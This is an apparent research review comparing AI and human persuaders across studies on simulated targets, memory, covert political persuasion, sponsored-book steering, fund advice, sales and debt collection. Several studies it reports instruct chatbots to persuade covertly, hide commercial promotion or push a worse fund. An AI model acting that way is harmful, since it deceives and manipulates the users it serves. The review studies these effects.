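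The evidence that the network resembles real people is more mixed. GPT-5.4 rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, against 80 for real ones and 65 for an ordinary LLM target, but this relies on one model to rate another's output. A stricter test compared simulated outcomes with those of real people who had started from similar beliefs. The network predicted these outcomes barely better than simpler methods did. Its average error was 14.3 points, against 14.5 for the ordinary LLM target and 15.1 when the prediction was simply the outcome of another person with similar starting beliefs. The researchers did not ask human persuaders to make the same forecasts.

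### Equations for stubborn jurors

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took the rules for changing one's mind from economics and cognitive science. They turned old trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a game. The prosecution reveals evidence in three rounds, and an LLM playing the court decides after each round whether to convict. One of the rules it can follow, known as Grether's model, comes to this when there are only two possibilities, guilty or innocent:

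new odds of guilt = (strength of the evidence)^β × (old odds of guilt)^α

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. When α and β both equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for rational belief change. Someone with a β below 1 under-reacts to evidence, and someone with an α below 1 gives too little weight to what they already believed.

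The rule also shows why timing can matter. Suppose a juror starts at even odds, then hears a witness whose evidence has a strength of 8 and an alibi with a strength of one half. Under Bayes' rule, the odds end at 4 to 1 (80%) in either order. If α is instead 0.5 and the juror applies the rule to each item in turn, hearing the witness first gives final odds of ½ × √8, or about 1.4 to 1 (59%). Hearing the alibi first gives 8 × √½, or about 5.7 to 1 (85%). A prosecutor should therefore present the witness last to this juror, but first to a juror whose α is above 1, so choosing the right moment depends on predicting how the other person thinks.

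Cheng and colleagues found that large models could follow such rules when given them in a prompt, while small ones often could not. Training three small models on the rules reduced the error in their beliefs by an average of 26.5% on parameter values that the training had not covered. The researchers also trained small models to play the prosecution. Models that practised against a mixture of simulated courts changed the court's beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models that practised only against rational courts, and they kept this advantage when GPT-5-mini played the court.

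All of these courts were LLMs. When the researchers varied the order of the evidence, the LLMs convicted more often if the prosecution's best evidence came first, which the researchers interpret as a bias towards early information. This tested the effect of timing on LLMs, not on people. The human decisions in the study are historical verdicts. The researchers fitted Grether's model to 56,623 cases and used the fitted values to instruct LLMs. The stronger models then matched the real verdicts roughly 5% to 9% more often than when given an ordinary description of a judge's character. This supports the equations as a description of people, but it doesn't show that a prosecutor who trained on them would persuade a live jury.

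### From simulated targets to real ones

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tested the same persuasion on real and simulated people. In an experiment with around 1,200 American adults, they tried to get people to use less plastic and act on climate change, using either a fixed text or a chatbot that talked for up to five rounds. They then repeated the experiment on about as many LLM simulations of those adults, based on the adults' characteristics, and on a similar number of wholly invented people.

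The simulated copies of real participants and the invented people both shifted significantly towards greener behaviour, while the real participants barely changed. The copies came closer to the real results than the invented people did, but they still exaggerated the effect, so knowing a participant's characteristics did not make the simulation reliable.

An LLM that plays a target still tends to go along with whoever is talking, as the repetition test showed. A simulated Daniel can also be enthusiastic about the bicycle without having to find the money and parking space that Daniel himself would need. Gausen adds that people differ in how easily they are influenced, and that influence can build up over repeated contact, which a test of the model's replies alone can't capture.

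Training makes these problems worse. A persuader that practises against a simulation will get better at whatever moves the simulation, including tactics that work only because of its quirks. MA2P's record of past successes could include such tactics, because it came from practice conversations with simulated targets. A developer can't tell from the simulated results alone whether a persuader has learned what works on people or only what works on GPT-4o-mini.

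### Forecasting which message will work

Simulation looks better at the easier task of predicting a message's average effect on people. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), published in *Nature*. They collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of the material, and the researchers compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

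*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. In the published version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that first appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. On a second collection of 15 very large experiments with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

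This is the best evidence that an LLM matches people at part of the skill. Pooled forecasts are a demanding standard because averaging many guesses partly cancels out individual errors. An experienced campaigner working alone might well do worse than the pool. Current models may do better than GPT-4.

But GPT-4's estimates were around twice the real effects, notes Steve Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology. Doubling every estimate doesn't change the order of the messages, so a campaign could still pick the best of ten, but it could badly misjudge whether to send any of them. If GPT-4 predicts that a charity's letter will raise 40p per recipient and the letter costs 30p to send, the charity expects to make 10p on each one, but at half the predicted effect it loses 10p.

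The overestimate also helps reconcile this study with the one on green behaviour. Simulated people can overreact to every message and still show which one works better. In the green-behaviour study, real people hardly responded to any message, so there was little difference in effect for a simulation to detect.

Combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones gave better forecasts than either alone, which suggests that GPT-4 and people make somewhat different mistakes. GPT-4 can also rank harmful messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether it could identify social media posts likely to lower people's intention to get a Covid vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone choose the most damaging of a set of existing ones.

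Ruth needs to predict how Daniel will reply, halfway through a conversation, to a message that depends on what he has already told her, which is a different problem from predicting average effects on a national sample. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) tests a small part of this. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, read a conversation and predicted what the user would be trying to do in the next message, such as supplying information or accepting a suggestion. Its predictions matched expert labels 71% of the time, compared with 88% when it could read the message first. The comparison included no human forecasters, so nobody knows whether 71% is good. No one seems to have had an LLM and an experienced salesperson choose between the same drafts in the middle of real conversations, then sent their choices to see whose worked, so the skill Ruth used on Daniel appears to be untested in AI.

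## Studies over weeks, on memory, repeated contact and tirelessness

When Daniel came back to the shop after eleven days, Ruth remembered the hill and the child who hates the rain, and began with them. An LLM can't do this unaided, because talking to a customer doesn't change the model. Its only information about Daniel is in its context, the text it receives along with his latest message. A memory system works by adding relevant details from earlier conversations to that text.

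### How an LLM agent remembers

The simplest way to give an agent memory is to paste the whole earlier conversation into the LLM's input. This keeps everything, but each reply costs more as the record grows, and eventually the record won't fit. Developers can instead have an LLM write notes after each conversation and supply them in the next one. If the notes mention the hill but not the rain, the agent can't bring up the rain. An agent can also store old messages in a database and retrieve the few that look relevant. Typically, software turns each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picks the old messages whose numbers are closest to the new message's. If Daniel says the forecast is awful, the search has to connect this with an old remark about his child.

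Cherif (2026), in *AgentMemBench*, compares five memory set-ups, including one that links past events in a graph and one that adds web searches. Some memory designs are specific to persuasion. *MERIT* (2026) describes one for an agent that sells insurance to simulated customers over several years. It stores a summary of each conversation, an estimate of how persuadable the customer is, the kinds of argument that have worked on them, and a record of concessions.

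Such memories are still unreliable over long periods. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) tested models on dialogues of up to 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that they performed worse as the dialogues got longer. Adding a separate memory system helped somewhat, improving results by an average of 3.5% to 12.7%. Remembered facts can also go out of date. If Daniel moves to a flat part of town, an agent that keeps mentioning the hill would do better with no memory. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) therefore requires agents to combine facts from several sessions and ignore those that are no longer true.

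AI models find it harder to use what they remember than to recall it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that some models score almost perfectly when asked questions about conversations of up to 35 sessions. The same models score only 40–60% on a test where they have to use what they learned in earlier tasks to complete later ones, such as making a plan that fits someone's preferences. Part of that drop may reflect the difficulty of the tasks, but *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) also warns that good recall of conversations doesn't necessarily carry over to tasks that depend on it. A sales agent might correctly answer a question about a customer's child and still suggest a test ride that doesn't suit the child. These scores don't show whether AI does better or worse than a human salesperson.

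### Four weeks with a chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford that mainly studied closeness between people and AI, but also switched the chatbot's memory on and off. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions of the chatbot sought a relationship by joking, expressing emotion, claiming experiences of their own and showing interest in the person, while others were cold and formal.

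The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model as it processed text:

steered activity = ordinary activity + λ × v

Here v is a direction learned from pairs of replies, one warm and one distant. A λ of 1 makes the model strongly relationship-seeking, −1 makes it strongly relationship-avoiding, and 0 leaves it unchanged. A computer assigned each participant one of five values of λ and a topic, either personal matters or British policy. It also assigned whether the chatbot would receive summaries of their earlier conversations.

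The table shows how much higher people with a relationship-seeking chatbot scored, on scales from 0 to 100, than people with a relationship-avoiding one.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 points |
| Likeable | 5.4 points |
| Helpful | 0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points |
| Felt understood and connected | 10.3 points |
| Relied on the chatbot or its advice | 2.7 points |
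| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 points |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |

Liking and attachment were highest at a warmth setting (λ) of about 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Warmth also lost some of its appeal. Relationship-seeking chatbots began 11 points ahead of formal ones on how engaging they were, but by the twentieth session their lead was 4 points, partly because people had come to like the formal ones more. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by an average of about 2 points a week, with most of the rise in the final week, and people felt less understood.

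At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing extra for the time a farewell took, and 44% chose to say one. The odds of a farewell were about twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in that group. The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, so the difference may not be entirely due to the month of contact. Average farewell rates did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots. Many people said goodbye even to the coldest version, and about 16% of them felt more negative towards it afterwards.

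Kirk and colleagues also classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they liked the chatbot less over time but missed it more. But the researchers sorted people into four groups by whether liking and missing the chatbot each went up or down, however slightly, so random variation alone would put about a quarter of people in each group. The comparison between chatbot versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, a review of 12 other studies found that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but the studies don't establish true attachment or a distinct addiction.

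Someone can be attached to a chatbot and sorry to lose it, yet still disagree with everything it argued for. Closeness might help a persuader indirectly, by bringing people back or getting them to talk about themselves, but that would need to be tested separately. The experiment also had no human partners, so it can't show whether a chatbot builds closeness as well as a person does.

### Does remembering people help to persuade them?

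Participants in the four-week experiment noticed when the chatbot had a memory. Asked whether it seemed to remember their earlier conversations, those whose chatbot had a memory gave an average of 84 out of 100, and the others gave 33. Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, but it made them see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend (3 points) and AI in general as slightly more conscious (4.5 points). People could also mistake warmth for memory, since among those whose chatbot had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13 points more personalised.

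The same participants also did weekly persuasion tasks, in which they discussed moral dilemmas or giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. Because memory was assigned at random, these tasks could show whether remembering people makes an AI more persuasive. Kirk and colleagues held the results back for a separate paper, which doesn't seem to have appeared.

The evidence so far is indirect. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the previous days, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's received no information about the person. People's sense of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness changed over the week, mainly because they kept talking to it and less because of the information it had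 about them. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and took advice. However, the chatbots were giving advice, not trying to persuade people of a chosen position.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan and Verberne, 2026) tested an assistant that argued against expert recommendations in everyday decisions, varying whether it was warm and whether it fitted its arguments to the user's situation. The neutral, untailored version persuaded people most. People who trusted the assistant more were also more persuaded, but neither warmth nor tailoring affected persuasion by raising trust. The study shows that mentioning personal details can fail to help an assistant persuade, or even make it less persuasive. Memory may still be useful, because a detail someone volunteered last week may matter more to them than facts about their general situation.

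### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Apart from memory, repeated contact might make an AI more persuasive because people come to trust it. The longest test so far is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose assistant resembling ChatGPT, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions for eight weeks. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two.

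At the end of the study, some of the people with an ordinary assistant also had a single, openly persuasive chat about basic income. That chat shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted them by 0.034. For a proposal of $1,500 a month, the researchers estimated that this meant a 21-percentage-point shift in support from the open chat and a 1-point shift from the covert persuasion. The uncertainty interval for the covert effect includes zero, so the effect may have been smaller than estimated.

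The covert version had few chances to discuss basic income. It brought up the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to encourage it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an AI that is always present but seldom tries to persuade, and doesn't show what eight weeks of daily argument would do.

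Lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain this, though. Among people who did receive the covert arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open chat's. The passages naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, so these people probably saw 140 to 200 words over two months, not far short of the 212 in the open chat. A similar amount of argument seems to have worked much better in one conversation than spread across several.

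The comparison still favours the open chat, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes of a person last seeing an argument, but measured the covert effect up to weeks afterwards. The covert effect was 0.099 among people who'd had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 when the window was a week. Fading would produce that pattern, but the figures don't prove it, because they depend on how people chose to use the assistant. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. As a result, we don't know how long the open chat's effect lasts.

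More exposure didn't bring more persuasion either. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would give the assistant. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the bottom third, but their attitudes moved no further than the bottom third's. Weekly surveys showed no build-up over time. People had so few persuasive conversations that the study could easily have missed a real effect from, say, the tenth one.

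Users also rated the covert version as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the ordinary assistant, and were less willing to keep using it. A salesperson who worked a product into every chat would run the same risk, but the experiment did not include one for comparison.

Familiarity did raise trust during the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, but this probably wouldn't add much persuasion. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments on conspiracy beliefs and found that each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with about 2 points more persuasion. If trust caused that difference, four weeks of familiarity would add roughly half a point.

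Claude lost some influence in the quiz by arguing for wrong answers, but an AI with a bad record doesn't necessarily lose all its influence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people used an assistant over several trials. Those who had used an unhelpful one knew it was often wrong, but it still persuaded 61% of them on the final trial, significantly more than chance.

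### How long one conversation lasts

If repeated contact adds little, a persuader needs the effect of each conversation to last. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024) is the best-known evidence that it can. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the belief in a sentence, participants rated their confidence in it, and the model then argued against it over three rounds. Confidence fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

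This surprised many psychologists, who had assumed that brief corrections could not durably shift such beliefs. The two experiments produced effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, but later work has generally found smaller ones. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which AI dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Effects in standard deviations can also mislead, because a study of believers leaves out everyone at the lower end of the scale, which narrows the spread of scores and makes a given fall look larger. In the 2026 repeat of the experiment, a fall of 13 points relative to the control group counted as 0.88 standard deviations.

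Costello and colleagues used the 2026 experiments to check two ways the original method could have exaggerated the change in belief. The summary that people rated often included their own evidence, so a lower rating might mean only that they had given up one bad argument. When the researchers removed that evidence, belief still fell by 13.3 points, compared with 10.9 with the original method. People had also just explained their reasons before giving the first rating, which could have affected it. When the researchers took that rating earlier, belief still fell by 10.3 points. In the second of the 2026 experiments, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% of the control group, which makes the change hard to explain as a minor concession.

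Changes in opinion about policy don't seem to last as well. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and the AI that beat the debaters kept about 15% of its effect at a later follow-up. In a smaller test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it. About 60% of the effect remained three weeks later, though that estimate is imprecise.

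The difference may arise because people keep hearing both sides of arguments about pensions or the monarchy, while few will meet anyone with a detailed reply to what GPT-4 told them about their own conspiracy theory. If so, how long persuasion lasts would depend less on the persuader than on what people hear afterwards.

A changed opinion may also not affect later choices. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a version of Hackenburg and colleagues' study of debaters and canvassers, includes a follow-up of the Save the Children experiment in which the researchers gave participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on that decision.

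All of these follow-ups measured how much of the effect of a past attempt remained. None tested a second attempt to persuade the same people, as a salesperson would make. A reminder might restore most of the lost effect, or people might have their objections ready by then.

### What tirelessness is worth

An AI could keep up its effort within a single conversation, from one conversation to the next, or in thousands of conversations at once. Some of these abilities help a persuader much more than others.

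Within a conversation, people usually stop changing their stance before an AI's tirelessness would matter. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, the share of people who changed their stance at each turn fell steadily, and from turn 21 onwards most kept the stance they had. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) uses a simple classifier to detect signs of persuasion in a model's internal activity as it processes a transcript. These signs peaked around the middle of human conversations but appeared only in the last turn or two of artificially generated ones, which is another reason not to rely on simulated targets. Continuing to reply patiently after dozens of turns is therefore unlikely to achieve much in an argument, though it might in customer service.

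LLMs also don't always keep to their position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, the LLMs changed their own stance too, and people who reasoned with them step by step shifted the LLM's response 41% of the time, so tirelessness is only part of the skill. Firm instructions to argue one side probably help, as they did in the contests with debaters, but those conversations lasted ten turns at most.

An LLM starts each conversation with the same instructions and an empty context, so nothing carries over that could wear it down. An agent with a memory is a partial exception, because its records grow and may become harder to use. People ought to be at a disadvantage here, though the experiments haven't shown it. The paid persuaders in the quiz showed no fatigue, but they worked for only half an hour. In the debaters' first experiment, each debater had about 18 conversations of 14 minutes, or a little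 over four hours in total. Nobody in these studies had to persuade strangers all day, every day, for a month, which is when a human persuader would be most likely to tire.

AI's clearest advantage is that it can hold many conversations at once. During the eight weeks of covert persuasion, Velez and colleagues' assistant held 202,521 conversations, or about 3,700 a day. At that rate, it would take less than three days to reach 10,000, the typical career total for a canvasser in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Most of the assistant's conversations had nothing to do with persuasion, but the software could have handled persuasive ones just as fast. A 14-minute conversation with a canvasser paid £140 an hour cost about £33, while the text an AI writes in that time costs pennies.

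AI persuaders lack people willing to talk to them. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters and offered to pay them, but only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Some of the emails doubtless went unread, and an established chatbot already has an audience. Still, the ability to talk to everyone at once is of little use to an AI if hardly anyone wants to discuss the subject, whereas a canvasser can at least get people to open the door.

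## Trials in selling, advising and asking for action

Velez and colleagues emailed nearly five million voters to find a few thousand who would talk to their assistant. Shops rarely have trouble finding people to talk to, because customers arrive wanting something and often have questions. Banks and lenders also deal with people who already have a decision to make. Trials in these settings record what people do with their money or what they sign, which is closer to what employers pay persuaders for than a rating on a 100-point scale. Some of these trials had no human persuaders, and results differed among those that did.

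### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from 5,495 Kindle titles. The readers expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so on average the sponsored books suited shoppers no better than the rest.

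| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person identified as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. Only 22.3% of the people who used the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, but those who did could usually identify the promoted books.

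Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels do not significantly reduce persuasion. But their standard errors are consistent with a drop of up to 12 points, and they tested the labelled version a few weeks later on new people. The labels may therefore have helped somewhat, but they clearly didn't protect most shoppers.

The chatbots talked down unsponsored books by adding warnings or describing them flatly, and they wrote about 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests that the chatbots had an advantage over the debaters because shoppers got most of their information about every option from the chatbot. The researchers had asked shoppers not to look the books up.

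Before revealing which books were sponsored, the researchers offered to swap each person's choice for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. But around two-thirds preferred the dollar, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. Most of them can't have cared much which book they got, which would make them easy to steer. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer people in the persuasion groups kept theirs.

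The chatbot had to infer a shopper's taste from a few typed sentences, which required some reading of the shopper's state of mind. No human bookseller did the same job, so the study can't show whether the chatbots read people as well as Ruth does. Because it covered a single visit, it also didn't test memory or tirelessness. It didn't vary the timing of the recommendation or have the chatbot predict how shoppers would respond to other pitches.

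### Two funds, one always worse

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, included human persuaders and used a decision with a right answer. Participants invested in one of two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index. One fund was dominated, meaning the other would pay more whatever the index did.

The funds differed only in their fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while fund B took 6 units and 3%. For someone who pays in 100 units at a time, this is what each payment is worth after both fees, before any growth:

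A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18

B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18

The index multiplies both figures by the same amount, so it can't change which is larger. Over the experiment's six payments, the best and worst cases come to:

| Index | Fund A pays | Fund B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 30% in every period | 1,479 | 1,512 |
| Falls 10% in every period | 376 | 385 |

Fund A is therefore the worse choice for this investor. It is the better choice for someone who pays in 40 units at a time (34.58 for A and 32.98 for B), because B's larger fixed charge takes a bigger share of a small payment. The two funds give the same result at payments of about 66.7 units. Investors had to settle on an amount before they saw the exact fees and chose a fund.

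Most investors first got advice from either OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or another person. A computer randomly chose which fund the adviser would promote. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose that fund. Some investors heard that the chatbot came from their bank, and that a participant playing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund.

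| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the dominated fund |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, neutral | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, from the bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary panel members | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Self-described financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| No advice | 63.7% | 63.7% |

The bank's chatbot beat the ordinary panel members by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and by 13.6 points when promoting the dominated one. Both differences are statistically significant. Knowing about the bank's interest made little difference to investors.

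The comparison with financial advisers is much less certain, because only 200 investors talked to an adviser. GPT-5 mini was 3.6 points more effective than the advisers at promoting the dominated fund, but the advisers' side of that comparison had only about 100 investors, so the true gap could be anywhere from 7 points in the advisers' favour to 14 in the AI's. Greubel and colleagues identified the advisers by the job title on their panel profiles, so some may have had little experience of selling funds.

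GPT-5 mini may have done better partly because it could work out which fund was better. When asked, it identified the better fund 99% of the time, whereas more than a third of unadvised investors chose the wrong one. Many of the ordinary advisers probably didn't know which fund was better either, and it's hard to argue well for a fund without understanding its fees. But bad advice also swayed investors who were likely to choose correctly on their own. Among those who paid in at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly without advice. When the adviser promoted the worse fund, this fell to 70.5% with a panel member and to about 48% with GPT-5 mini.

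The investors had little to lose. At 400 units to the pound, the 33-unit difference in the table's best case is worth 8p, and the worst possible mistake cost about 13p. Somebody choosing a pension, with much more money at stake, might check the chatbot's claims or ask a second adviser.

Advisers needed few of a persuader's skills here. GPT-5 mini had information from the start on how much the investor was paying in, so there was nothing important left to find out. Investors most often sent just one message, so timing hardly mattered, and memory and tirelessness didn't matter at all. A good first answer was usually enough, and the researchers did not test how GPT-5 mini or the human advisers chose what to include in it.

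### Chatbots against live-chat staff

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes the best-known early trial of automated selling, published by Luo and colleagues in 2019, in which chatbots offered customers loan renewals. When customers didn't know they were dealing with a machine, the chatbots sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80%.

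Tannenbaum's own trial suggests that disclosing that a seller is an AI no longer has to reduce sales so much. Between May and September 2026, 20 websites that sold furniture, beauty products or holiday accommodation randomly offered visitors a chat with either their usual staff or Javo, a sales agent that introduced itself as an AI. The 59 staff had a median of just over two years in the job and worked their normal shifts. Of the visitors who started a chat, 11.26% bought or booked with Javo and 11.20% with the staff. Javo's rate was 0.5% higher in relative terms, with an interval from −5.0% to 6.0%.

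Taken at face value, this is the best evidence that an AI matches people who sell for a living, because even the lower end of the interval puts Javo only about half a percentage point behind staff. But Tannenbaum runs the company that makes Javo, and did not register the study in advance or report any independent statistical review. The paper also gives two margins for calling Javo no worse than staff, 10% when describing the design and 7% when reporting the results, although the result falls within both. The customers who started chats with Javo may also have differed from those who started chats with staff, since someone willing to ask an AI about a sofa might not bother a member of staff.

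Some of the other results are hard to believe. On a wider set of websites, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chatbot, and by 16.9% compared with a similar agent running on GPT-5.2. This implies that adding the GPT-5.2 agent cut revenue per visitor by about 6%, even though about 92% of visitors never sent it a message. Until someone without a stake in Javo repeats the trial, its result is better treated as a promising claim than as proof that AI matches human sellers.

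The transcripts are more useful for judging separate skills. An LLM coded them, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human coders.

| Share of conversations in which the seller... | Javo | GPT-5.2 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about needs before recommending anything | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| Tied a recommendation to a stated need | 78% | 58% | 72% |
| Resolved an objection | 60% | 39% | 57% |
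| Proposed a definite next step | 88% | 68% | 78% |

GPT-5.2 asked about needs less often than the staff did, although it was instructed to ask first. This matches MindGames, where o3 stated facts before finding out what the target wanted. Javo's developers trained it on 4.6 million commercial conversations, including pairs of replies made at similar points. In each pair, one reply was followed by progress towards a sale and the other by a stall. If the results hold up, that training closed most of the gap in asking, which would mean developers can correct this weakness in LLMs.

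The training also used real customers' reactions, which avoids teaching the model tactics that work only on simulated customers. The model can still learn the wrong lesson from a sale, because a customer who was already keen might have bought regardless of the reply.

Live selling required Javo and the staff to read customers and judge when to propose the next step. The trial measured how often they did these things, but not how well they chose the moment. It also did not test whether they remembered earlier visits or ask them to predict how customers would respond to different messages. Because the staff worked ordinary shifts, comparing sales by hour could have tested whether tiredness reduced their sales but not Javo's, but Tannenbaum compared only averages.

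*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on a large international shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3%. The control group had no live help before buying, so the figure doesn't show how the chatbot would compare with sales staff.

The extra sales came from more people buying, not from customers spending more, and less experienced customers accounted for a disproportionate share. Fang and colleagues can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of making the shop easier to use. For example, a customer who wants a charger needs little persuading once she learns that it fits her phone.

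### Collecting overdue debts

People who owe money already know the caller wants them to pay, and many would rather not. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both human and AI callers to chase late payments, and found that the human callers did much better.

The AI was far simpler than an LLM agent. It sorted each reply into one of seven categories, such as a request for more time or a claim to have paid already, and answered from a script in an obviously synthetic voice. The company took a random sample of borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time and had people make all the calls to half of them. The AI called the other half on days 2 to 5 after the due date, and then people took over. The researchers measured repayments as a share of the overdue amount, discounting later payments slightly.

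| Days after the due date | Shortfall when the AI called first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 0.7 points |

Human callers made up most of the shortfall within days of taking over from the AI, but never all of it. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of their next twelve monthly payments. The early shortfall was much larger than the differences among human callers. On day 2, borrowers assigned to callers with four months' experience or less repaid only about 1 point less than those assigned to senior callers, and that gap soon closed.

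In the first call that a borrower answered, conversations with the AI were on average 31 seconds shorter than those with human callers, and the AI obtained a promise to pay 21 percentage points less often. Borrowers were also less likely to keep promises made to the AI. Human callers phoned more often, but the researchers estimated that the longer gaps between the AI's calls explained only 1.7 percentage points of its shortfall on day 2.

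The task called for several of the five skills. A caller had to find out why the borrower hadn't paid, judge when to press for a promise, and choose when to call again. Neither the AI nor the human callers depended much on personal memory at this stage, because the AI's script stayed the same from day to day and the company usually moved a human caller's cases to someone else the next day unless the borrower had promised to pay. The study did not test whether either could predict how borrowers would respond to alternative messages.

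The study also tested the effect of the AI's persistence, using a second group of debts. Debts of 300 yuan or less (about $42) stayed with the AI, while people took over larger ones by the sixth day, so Choi and colleagues compared borrowers just below and just above that limit. The AI trailed people by 9 points after a month and 5 points after a year. By then human callers had largely given up, but the AI was still calling each remaining borrower almost twice a day. Those calls may have recovered some of the money, but they did not make up for the AI's worse start. The AI also had room to catch up because people had already collected most of what they were going to get.

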